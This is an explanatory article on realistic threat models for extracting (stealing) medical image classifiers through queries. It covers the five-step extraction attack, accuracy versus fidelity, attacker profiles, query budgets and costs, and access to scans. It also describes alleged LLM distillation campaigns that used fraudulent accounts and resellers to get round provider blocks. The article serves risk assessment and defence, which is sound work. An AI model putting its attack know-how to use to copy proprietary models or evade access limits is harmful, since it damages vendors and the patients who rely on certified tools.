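# Realistic threat models for extracting medical image classifiers with limited labelled data

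## What model extraction is and how its success is measured

Model extraction is the practice of querying a deployed machine-learning model and training a copy of it on the outputs. A hospital that buys image classification as a service is well placed to do this. Suppose it pays a company for each ultrasound scan it sends to the company's gallbladder-cancer classifier. The model stays on the company's servers, and the hospital gets back a label, "malignant" or "not malignant". If the hospital saves each scan with its label, after a few thousand scans it has a dataset it could use to train its own classifier and then cancel the contract.

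In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) describe a market in which companies sell hospitals and clinicians access to a model while hiding its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour), architecture and training data. Labelling medical images usually requires an expert, so they argue that a competitor could develop its own model far more cheaply by taking labels from someone else's.

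Many authors call model extraction "model stealing". The deployed model is the target model, which many papers call the "victim", and the copy is the substitute model, also called the "thief" or "surrogate". An attacker is anyone who trains such a copy without permission, including a customer who has paid for every query.

### The basic attack

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the same five steps.

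1. The attacker gathers images. They need no labels, since the target will supply them.
2. The attacker chooses which images to send and submits them. Each submission is a query, and the query budget is the most queries the attacker can make, whether money, the interface or the provider's monitoring sets the limit.
3. The attacker records each answer next to its image.
4. The attacker trains a substitute on these pairs. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, recommend starting from a public network that someone has already trained on other images, replacing its last layer with one that has an output for each of the target's classes, and then adjusting the weights to fit the recorded answers.
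5. The attacker tests the substitute on images held back from training.

Raj and colleagues allowed themselves 5,000 queries and kept a tenth of the answers for choosing training settings. An attacker can send all the images at once or in rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that working in rounds lowers the total number of queries, because the answers from one round guide the choice of images for the next.

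### What the target returns

The least informative answer is a hard label, which gives only the predicted class. Some services return probability scores instead, such as 5% normal, 41% benign and 54% malignant for one scan. The hard label for that scan would be "malignant", the same as for a scan scored 99% malignant, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell a borderline case from an obvious one.

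For simple models the difference is enormous. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, worked it out for logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a probability $p$ from $d$ input numbers $x$ by the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$. The attacker wants the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

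so every returned probability supplies one linear equation, and $d+1$ suitable queries recover the model completely. Their attacks on such models took 41 queries on average. For multiclass regression and small neural networks, attacks that saw only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that solved equations.

A deep image classifier has millions of weights and no such easy solution, but probabilities still help. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) surveyed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and reports that every paper that compared the two kinds of answer got better substitutes from probabilities.

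Medical products may also return an explanation, typically a heatmap of the regions of the scan that most influenced the prediction. Grad-CAM is a common method for making these heatmaps. An attacker can train the substitute to reproduce the heatmap as well as the label, which *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, describes as an extra training target. How much this would help against a medical classifier is unknown. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers and found none that combined explanations with real images from outside the target's data distribution.

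### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of test images on which a model gives the true label. Fidelity, which some papers call agreement, is the share on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the substitute, and $y_i$ for the true label of test image $x_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Over $N$ test images,

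$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big).$$

Here are ten invented scans, each malignant (M) or benign (B), with the answers of a target and two substitutes.

| Scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
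| True label | M | M | M | B | B | B | B | B | M | B | | |
| Target | M | M | M | B | B | B | B | B | B | M | 80% | |
| Substitute A | B | M | M | B | B | B | B | B | B | M | 70% | 90% |
| Substitute B | B | M | M | B | B | B | B | B | M | B | 90% | 70% |

Both substitutes miss the cancer in scan 1. Substitute A repeats the target's mistakes on scans 9 and 10, which raises its fidelity and lowers its accuracy. Substitute B classifies those two scans correctly, so it is more accurate than A but has lower fidelity.

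Knowing both models' accuracy only narrows fidelity to a range. If the target has accuracy $a$ and the substitute $b$, both are right on at least $a+b-1$ of the images, so they agree on those. Only one is right on at least $|a-b|$ of the images, so they disagree on those. For a target at 80% and a substitute at 90%, fidelity could be anything from 70% to 90%.

The two measures can also rank real attacks differently. Raj and colleagues made two copies of a gallbladder classifier with the same architecture and query budget but different rules for choosing the queries. One copy reached 71.31% accuracy and 68.85% agreement, while the other reached 66.39% accuracy and 71.31% agreement. A substitute can also be more accurate than its target. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The target classified 93.61% of test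 images correctly, and a substitute trained on its labels reached 96.67%, with 93.50% agreement. The substitute had an advantage because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while the target was trained from scratch.

That substitute matched the target on 98.44% of the images that the target classified correctly, but on only 21.13% of those it got wrong. Correct answers usually depend on visible features that a second network can also learn, but many errors arise by chance in a single training run. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that accurate targets are easier to replicate and that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This limit is only a tendency, since one of their substitutes reached 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy.

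Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in their survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* that measuring fidelity requires no true labels. An attacker can therefore estimate it by holding back some of the target's answers, but the estimate holds only for images like the ones held back. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a substitute trained on 1,000 synthetic images agreed with its target on 88.66% of the attacker's held-back synthetic images but on only 65.86% of real test images. With a collection of real photographs harder than CIFAR-10, the attacker would instead have underestimated the substitute's fidelity.

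An average fidelity score also doesn't show which patients the substitute and target disagree on. Of two substitutes with 90% fidelity, one might differ from the target on scattered patients and the other mostly on patients from one group. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines this problem, starting from earlier evidence that models of similar accuracy can differ in fairness.

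Readers of older papers should check the definitions, since what Tramèr and colleagues call "extraction accuracy" is fidelity.

### Theft and reconnaissance

The measure that matters depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, which has an economic motive, from reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack.

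A thief wants a model that performs the task accurately. The hospital that wants to stop paying fees has no use for the target's mistakes and would prefer substitute B. A substitute's accuracy is hard to interpret without the target's accuracy and the own-labels baseline, which is the accuracy of the model the attacker could have trained on its own labelled images without any queries. Correia-Silva and colleagues included such a baseline in their experiments.

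An attacker who extracts a model for reconnaissance needs fidelity. One use of the substitute is to prepare adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer. These are much easier to design with a model whose weights the attacker can inspect, so the attacker designs them on the substitute and then submits them to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind, using only its hard labels, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. They designed their queries to trace the boundaries between the target's classes, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. Another use is membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

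Papers on reconnaissance often report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the substitute that also fool the target. These figures are hard to compare between papers because examples with bigger alterations generally transfer more easily, and the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the twelve papers that Oliynyk and colleagues checked.

Accuracy and fidelity often fall or rise together. *ADS-C* (2026), which tests a defence that alters the target's probability scores, reports that agreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.83 to 0.52 as the copy's accuracy also fell. But low fidelity alone does not protect a provider from competitors, because the provider would still lose a customer to substitute B.

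Neither goal requires the target's actual weights, and in general an attacker cannot recover them from the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built with ReLU, a common unit that passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that enters a unit by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number leaves the network's answers unchanged, so many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. Making a copy that matches the target on every possible input can also be infeasible, because they construct small networks for which the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

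### Distillation and stolen files

The training step in extraction closely resembles knowledge distillation, a standard way of compressing a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student" that imitates its outputs. In ordinary distillation, the same organisation often owns both models, and the student's developers can usually inspect the teacher's internals and use its training data. Some forms use only the teacher's final outputs, and the procedure is then the same as extraction, except that the teacher's owner permits it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats extraction research as the technical basis of unauthorised distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers through many accounts.

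Model extraction differs from copying the file that holds the weights, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes as direct model theft. Copying the file gives the attacker the target model itself, with perfect fidelity and no queries, so limits on queries or answers don't prevent it.

### Threat models and grades of data

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is accuracy, fidelity or transferability. Knowledge covers the images the attacker holds, the kind of output the target returns, the target's architecture and any useful pretrained networks. If the attacker can only send queries, capability is mainly the query budget.

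For images, the literature distinguishes four grades:

- Original data comes from the same distribution as the target's training images, for example further scans from the hospital that supplied them.
- Problem-domain data shows the same kind of image for the same task but comes from another source, such as another hospital's scans.
- Non-problem-domain data has nothing to do with the task, as when an attacker sends everyday photographs to a chest X-ray classifier.
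- In a data-free attack, the attacker trains the substitute on synthetic images only.

The 2023 survey uses "original" only for the images that trained the target, while the 2025 review, like the list above, also applies it to unseen images from the same distribution.

A success rate indicates little about risk unless the threat model is also stated. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the same substitute architecture, trained with 5,000 hard-label queries to the same target, reached 88.54% fidelity with original data, 82.24% with problem-domain data and 69.52% with synthetic images. Someone who read only the first figure would overestimate an attacker who has no real images. The query budget matters as much, and *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting one final score. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers in the 2025 review explicitly defined a threat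 model, and some defined one that their experiments did not follow.

### From prediction services to medical images

The 2023 survey traces the idea to 2005, when Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues applied it to commercial services, training models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then extracting them through the public interfaces. Extracting a logistic regression for handwritten digits from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The same year, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for deep image classifiers to prepare for other attacks.

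In 2018 Correia-Silva and colleagues copied three deep image classifiers by querying them with more than three million unrelated photographs, and the copies kept at least 93.7% of the targets' performance. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied complex image models without knowing the models' training data. Attacks on this scale suit a researcher who has plenty of photographs and can query the target without limit. Raj and colleagues considered such large query budgets impractical for medical images and instead assumed 5,000 queries, hard labels and publicly available scans from outside the target's training data.

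## Deciding who could attack and what access they have

Whether 5,000 queries is a realistic budget depends on the attacker. A hospital with a subscription can submit every scan it takes, while a stranger may only be able to use a demonstration on the vendor's website. An assessor should therefore begin by listing who could plausibly copy the classifier and what access each has without breaking into any system.

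Standard names for attacks help in a written assessment. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists model extraction among eleven known attacks. It gives the matching entries as NISTAML.031 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy and AML.T0024.002 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. How plausible the attack is depends on the product's customers, rivals and price.

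### Three attackers

| | End-user | Competitor in the same field | Outsider with no medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hospital or clinic that pays for the classifier, or a person with a diagnostic phone app | A company that sells, or plans to sell, a classifier for the same task | A student, hobbyist or criminal |
| Motive | To stop paying fees | To save on expert labels and catch up sooner | To sell a copy, to prepare another attack, or curiosity |
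| Lawful access | Full, for its own patients' scans | Little, unless it buys a licence or works with a hospital that has one | A public demonstration, free trial or app, if one exists |
| Technical skill | Low in most clinics, high in some university hospitals | High | Anything from low to high |
| Knowledge of the target's design | The manual and published studies | The same, plus experience of what works for the task | Published studies |
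| Loss if the vendor finds out | The contract, a tool its doctors rely on, and possibly a lawsuit | A lawsuit, its reputation with hospitals, and possibly its product's certification | Often only an account |

These are judgements about typical cases, and an assessor should correct them for the product at hand.

End-users have the easiest access. A hospital's doctors would submit the scans anyway, so the answers cost nothing extra. The hospital's motive is limited, because copying the classifier saves at most the licence fee, and the hospital would then have to maintain the copy and answer for its mistakes. A hospital group with many sites and its own machine-learning team has more to gain than a single clinic. Someone using a phone app to check one mole has almost nothing to gain from copying the app's skin classifier.

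A competitor has the skill and a better motive, and there are many competitors. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted 173 radiology AI products with European certification in March 2023, from 90 vendors. The field is much smaller within a single task. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a review of software that finds broken bones on X-rays, identified seven certified products from six companies, all founded between 2015 and 2019. A vendor in a field that small can name its likely competitors.

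A competitor that copied a model would save on labels and development time but would still have to pay for certification. Antonissen and colleagues explain that European law requires each AI product to have clinical evidence before certification and monitoring afterwards, and that newer rules have made the process longer and more expensive. They think these rules are one likely reason that only four new products entered the European market in 2022, compared with 44 in 2020. The competitor would need its own clinical evidence, and would probably also have to tell the certifying body where its training labels came from, or conceal their source.

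The competitor's weak point is access, because a vendor can refuse to sell to it. It could get round a refusal through a hospital that already has a licence. For example, a hospital might try two fracture products on the same patients before choosing one. It would then hold the first vendor's outputs for thousands of scans while working closely with the second vendor, which might offer a discount in return for "comparison data". This would combine the hospital's access with the competitor's skill, so an assessment that treats the two separately would miss the threat.

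None of the three is likely to know the target's architecture. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a study of 14 certified imaging products from 13 vendors, criticises their lack of transparency. Two-thirds of the products that Antonissen and colleagues counted had at least one peer-reviewed paper, but most of the recent papers measured diagnostic accuracy. The evidence that vendors submit for certification is not public. An attacker can therefore find out how well a product works more easily than how it was built. Not knowing the architecture is only a modest obstacle, since an attacker can still start from a public pretrained network.

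### Why practitioners do or do not worry about extraction

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a 32-question survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, mostly in companies. Healthcare was the largest field, with 18 participants. The researchers described each attack in two sentences without naming it, then asked how relevant it was and why. For extraction, 45 participants gave reasons it was relevant and 40 gave reasons it was not. Two researchers sorted the reasons independently, and the counts below include only those they agreed on.

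| Reasons why extraction is relevant | Count | Reasons why it is irrelevant | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of intellectual property | 8 | It does not fit the use case | 13 |
| General harm to the business | 5 | Outsiders cannot query the model | 7 |
| Profit for a competitor | 5 | It is hard to do | 4 |
| Financial loss | 4 | An attacker would gain little | 3 |
| It is easy to do | 4 | The model is soon out of date | 3 |
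| An attacker would have a motive | 3 | The model runs on devices that attackers can already inspect | 3 |

The numbers are too small to rank the reasons, but the reasons still make a useful checklist. Some don't carry over to medicine. One participant thought outsiders would lack the domain knowledge to interpret the model's output. That might stop a hobbyist, but hospitals and rival imaging companies employ people who read scans. The point about devices is more serious for a medical vendor, because software installed on a clinic's computer may expose the weights file, and anyone who copies that file has no need for an extraction attack.

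Grosse and colleagues also asked about real incidents, and 17.3% of the 139 participants had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Among the incidents they described clearly enough to classify, three were evasion (altering inputs to fool a model), two were poisoning (corrupting the training data), and none were extraction. When asked for the most pressing security challenges, before the researchers had mentioned any attack, only one participant named model stealing, while seven named poisoning.

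This is weak evidence that extraction is rare. A company notices evasion or poisoning when its model starts giving wrong answers, but extraction leaves the model working normally. If a customer trains a substitute on the model's answers to routine scans, the vendor sees only routine scans.

### How often outsiders can query a model

A year later, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the same group (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gave 271 practitioners, 15.5% of them in healthcare, an anonymous 43-question survey. Participants said whether third parties could access their training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model itself, and how many queries were possible.

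The most common arrangement, at 32.8% of participants, let third parties submit inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the training data nor the weights. Another 25.1% allowed no access. For extraction, the relevant figures are the 44.5% of participants who let third parties see outputs and the 35.3% who also let them choose the inputs. In about 9% of the sample, then, an attacker could see outputs but not choose inputs. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks under that restriction.

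They then took 40 published extraction attacks from the 2023 survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber and compared the number of queries these attacks need with the number that practitioners allow.

| Number of queries | Practitioners whose model allows this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
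| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Of the 40 attacks, 25 need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of practitioners set their query limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes impractical numbers of queries and advise aiming for fewer than 100.

The mismatch is smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works against every model with a higher limit. The rows add up to about 29% of practitioners allowing at least 100 queries and 24% allowing at least 1,000. A 5,000-query attack would be possible against 17% to 24% of the models, depending on where limits fall within the 1,000 to 100,000 band. Among practitioners who allow any queries, more than half allow at least 1,000.

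These figures may also understate access to a medical product. The questionnaire separated access "within a company", which included employees and clients, from access by third parties, meaning anyone, and a hospital that pays for a classifier is a client. The third-party figures therefore describe the outsider in the attacker table, and perhaps a competitor without a licence, but are weak evidence of the end-user's access. Some participants may not have kept to this distinction, since only 39.5% said that third parties could query their model but 44.4% gave a query limit above zero.

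The answers are self-reported, date from 2023, come mostly from Europe and North America, and cover every kind of data. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between how many queries a company allowed and its size, its security knowledge or the number of inputs to its model. An assessor therefore can't infer a vendor's query limit from these traits and has to look at the product.

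### What imaging products return and how customers reach them

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, which buyers call computer-aided detection (CAD), is a good example because charities and governments buy it and publish details. According to the Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, most products return more than a hard label. They give a score between 0 and 100 or between 0 and 1, and a second image that marks suspicious regions with a heatmap or boxes. The health service sets a threshold and refers patients who score above it for further tests.

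The score may not be a true probability, but it helps an attacker in much the same way, because it ranks the scans from least to most suspicious and a substitute model can learn to reproduce that ranking. Raj and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only hard labels, so an attacker with one of these products would get more information from each query than they assumed.

Some products also check for many findings at once. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists Annalise Enterprise CXR, which detects 124 findings on a chest X-ray. If the customer can see the result for each finding, a single query yields 124 labels. Other products in the same study outline the prostate or measure its volume, and copying those is a different problem from copying a classifier.

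Customers usually submit images as DICOM files, the standard format for medical scans. The Global Fund, which finances tuberculosis programmes, lists X-ray machines that work with any computer-aided detection (CAD) product that accepts DICOM, and names three: qXR, CAD4TB and InferRead. Because the format is shared, a file from another hospital or a public dataset may pass for a new patient's scan, but whether the software will process it depends on the installation. A product that takes images only from a connected X-ray machine limits the attacker to patients who are there to be scanned, while one that accepts uploaded files lets the customer submit its entire archive. An assessor can check this in an afternoon by uploading an old scan.

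Where the software runs also affects who can query the model and whether the vendor can see the queries. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can count and inspect queries. If the model runs on a computer in the clinic, possibly with no internet connection, the vendor may never see them. With a web page or phone app, anyone who opens an account may be able to submit images, including outsiders and competitors who would have no access to a hospital installation.

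### What a query costs

The cost of extracting a CAD model depends heavily on how the vendor charges for it. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026) gives the terms that two global health organisations negotiated in July 2026 with the makers of CAD4TB and Genki. Public and non-profit buyers in low- and middle-income countries now pay $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray unit for unlimited scans, down from $7,000 to $12,000. A clinic that has paid this annual fee can therefore make further queries at no extra charge.

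Other buyers pay for a fixed number of scans. *CHEST X-RAY COMPUTER-AIDED DETECTION TB*, an entry in the supply catalogue of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, lists CAD4TB as a package of 5,000 readings, the same limit that Raj and colleagues chose for their experiments.

Bashir, Kik and colleagues compared the cost per scan of four CAD products in a study of Pakistan's plans for national tuberculosis screening. CAD4TB and InferRead were cheapest, at $0.19 to $2.78 per screen. The other two, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR, matched the $0.70 to $0.93 cost of a radiologist's reading only where clinics screened large numbers of people. At the CAD4TB and InferRead rates, 5,000 queries would cost between $950 and $13,900. An end-user would have paid this for its patients' care anyway, but a competitor would be paying only for labels, and would save money only if experts charge more to label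 the same scans.

These prices are for poor countries and one disease. A hospital in a rich country may pay much more, which would give it a stronger motive to copy the classifier.

The contract determines what a customer risks by copying the classifier. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's announcement covers price, installation, updates and maintenance, but not whether a buyer may train a model on the scores. An assessor should check the contract itself for bans on training with outputs or passing them to other companies, a cap on scans and a right to audit. A ban on training would give the vendor grounds to sue, which matters more to a hospital or an established company than to an anonymous outsider. It would not physically stop a hospital from saving its results, which it must often do for patients' records.

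### Low, middle and high query budgets

When the licence sets no limit, the supply of scans does. A rough budget is then

$$\text{queries} = \text{X-ray units} \times \text{scans per unit per day} \times \text{working days per year} \times \text{years}.$$

A busy unit that takes 100 chest X-rays a day on 250 days a year would produce 25,000 queries. The daily figure of 100 is an assumption, and an assessor should replace it with the hospital's own count.

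Vendors' publicity allows a rough check on how many scans one site handles. DeepTek, which makes Genki, states in the Clinton Health Access Initiative's announcement that it works at more than 2,000 sites and reaches one patient every five seconds, which is about 6.3 million patients a year, or some 3,000 per site. Delft Imaging, which makes CAD4TB, reports 55 million people screened with more than 3,000 installations, or about 18,000 per installation across all years. Both figures mix large hospitals with small clinics, and Delft's covers several kinds of product, but they suggest that thousands of scans a year is normal for one site and 25,000 is high.

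| Budget | Queries | Who could have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | An outsider or unlicensed competitor with a trial account or public demonstration | Limits under 100 are the commonest finite limit among the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed |
| Middle | 5,000 | A clinic, or a competitor that buys a package of scans | One MSF package, or between one and two years at an average DeepTek site |
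| High | 25,000 a year | A busy hospital with an unlimited licence | 100 scans a day on 250 days |

Of the 40 published attacks, an attacker with 100 queries could attempt the five that need the fewest. With 5,000 queries, an attacker could attempt at least 14, plus some of the 16 that need between 1,000 and 100,000. The other ten need more than 100,000. A single busy unit would take four years to make 100,000 queries, and a hospital group with four such units would take one year. An unlimited licence for software that accepts old files could shorten this to days.

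The advice to study attacks with fewer than 100 queries therefore suits the outsider, but it would understate the risk from a paying hospital. A test with 5,000 queries is closer to what an ordinary customer can do. The query budget is also only an upper limit on the number of useful answers, because most people in a screening programme are healthy. A clinic with 25,000 scans may hold only a few hundred that show the disease.

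### Whether competitors really do this

The clearest public accusations concern language models. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they broke Anthropic's terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would have done little to stop them.

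On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the six companies have taken billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say that it shortened development and cut costs. They also say the companies hid behind resellers and grey-market intermediaries, switched routes when a provider blocked them, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

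The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that she had not read the reports and that China's progress came from its own scientific strength. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, but also defended distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry had not answered the allegations against individual companies, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so by September 10.

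Anthropic is a commercial rival of the companies it accused, and the US and Chinese governments are in open dispute over AI, but some evidence comes from outside both camps. For Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of leading American ones. According to the article, distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much competitors train on each other's outputs, how they do it, and whether it is wrong.

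None of these accusations concerns a medical image classifier, and copying is harder in medicine. Anyone can write millions of questions for a language model, but a competitor needs suitable scans before it can query a fracture detector. Among a language-model provider's many customers, 24,000 false accounts can go unnoticed. A company that installs software hospital by hospital knows whom it has sold to, so the six fracture-detection companies could not pose as thousands of clinics.

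The language-model cases show that well-funded companies will probably copy a rival when access is easy and the savings are large, even if the terms of service forbid it. The accused companies allegedly used false accounts and intermediaries to get around restrictions. For a medical vendor, the closest equivalent to an intermediary is a customer hospital that passes its results to a competitor, and the hospital would not need false accounts.

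## Finding out which images and labels each attacker can get

Access to a classifier is of little use without scans to send it, and both medical scans and reliable diagnoses for them are hard to get. An assessor should count images and labels separately, because an attacker who is short of one may have plenty of the other. A hospital may hold 100,000 chest X-rays but few machine-readable diagnoses. A start-up may have only a few hundred scans, all carefully labelled by specialists. An outsider has only the images and labels that are public.

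These shortages affect what each attacker can gain from the target. The hospital would use it as a labelling oracle, only to get labels for images it already holds. The start-up has few images to submit, so a generous query limit helps it less. Extraction experiments often ignore labels that the attacker would have. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, queried their target with ImageNet photographs and discarded the photographs' labels to imitate an attacker who has none, whereas a real attacker with a labelled medical dataset would keep its labels.

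### Privacy law and ethics approval

In the United States the main restriction on scans is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital may send a patient's scan to a classifier as part of that patient's care. Uploading ten years of old scans to collect labels, or giving them to another company, is harder to justify as care.

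The usual solution is to de-identify the scans, because the rule doesn't cover data that no longer identifies a patient. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains the two accepted methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes a fixed list of identifiers. The National Law Review gives the list, which includes medical record numbers, device serial numbers, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". Under Expert Determination, a qualified person determines that the risk of identifying anyone from the data is very small.

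Scans carry identifiers in several places. A DICOM file stores the patient's details alongside the image, some machines print a name onto the picture, and software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review of 146 brain-imaging datasets, found 36 that explicitly mentioned anonymisation. Providers had removed the face in 11 of these and everything outside the brain in eight. Chest X-rays take less work to anonymise, so a hospital can share them more easily than head scans.

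The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) will give companies another route to patient data. It will let organisations apply to reuse health records for approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms for medical devices. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, the rules on reuse start to apply to most kinds of data in March 2029 and to the rest, such as genomic data, in March 2031. Until then, companies depend on the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, and on national rules.

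A competitor could apply if its project counts as research that benefits patients or health services. It would have to name everyone who will see the data and describe the tools it will use. The authority then has three months to decide, the hospital has three months to hand over the data, and the authority has two more to make it available. The whole process can take up to eight months, or 14 if the authority and the hospital both use their extensions.

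The competitor would then work on the scans inside a secure computing environment, from which it could download only non-personal data. It could not show the scans to anyone not named in the permit. Sending them to a rival's online classifier would break these rules, and the fine for extracting personal data is up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The competitor would also have to publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

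The regulation should therefore help a company that trains its own model more than one that copies another's. If competitors can lawfully train on real scans, the own-labels baseline rises and extraction adds less. It is unclear how authorities will treat anonymous scans. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, authorities must supply anonymised data where possible, and can supply pseudonymised data, which someone with the key could trace back to patients, only where the purpose requires it. If an authority accepts that a set of X-rays is anonymous, a company might be able to download it and send it anywhere.

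Hospitals usually also require approval from an ethics committee before staff use patients' scans for research. A hospital that wants to train a substitute openly can apply, but an employee doing it in secret can't. For public datasets, an assessor often can't check whether approval was obtained. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) covers 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Of the tasks that needed ethics approval, 35% gave no information about whether the organisers had obtained it.

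### Whether attackers may send public scans to a vendor

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a paper on image classifiers in general, argues that nobody should assume an attacker lacks realistic images, because public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled data from any domain. The argument is sound for everyday photographs, but whether it holds for medical images depends on the type of scan.

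Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Project Imaging-X*, catalogued more than 1,000 open medical image datasets released since 2000. Most hold only thousands of images, and many serve one narrow task. Exceptions include CT-RATE, which has 25,692 chest CT scans from 21,304 patients. A dataset of a few thousand images could supply much of a 5,000-query budget, but only if its images match the target classifier's body part and type of scan. Ultrasound datasets are especially scarce. Among MRI, CT and ultrasound, Reinke and colleagues found that ultrasound's share of competition tasks was about a sixth of its share of clinical imaging in the United States. The median classification task had 450 training cases.

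Many public datasets also come with conditions. Organisers had made 81% of the competition datasets publicly available, but 38% required registration and 20% required the organisers' approval. Of the licences, 44% were Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. Such bans were less common in the brain-imaging review, where 82 of the 146 datasets allowed commercial use, 16 forbade it, and 48 stated no licence. An assessor has to read the terms of each dataset an attacker might use.

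The research repository PhysioNet distributes MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, only to credentialed users, though researchers often call the dataset public. According to the MIMIC website, users must take a course in human subjects research and sign a data use agreement. In it, they promise to use the data only for lawful scientific research and not to share access with anyone else.

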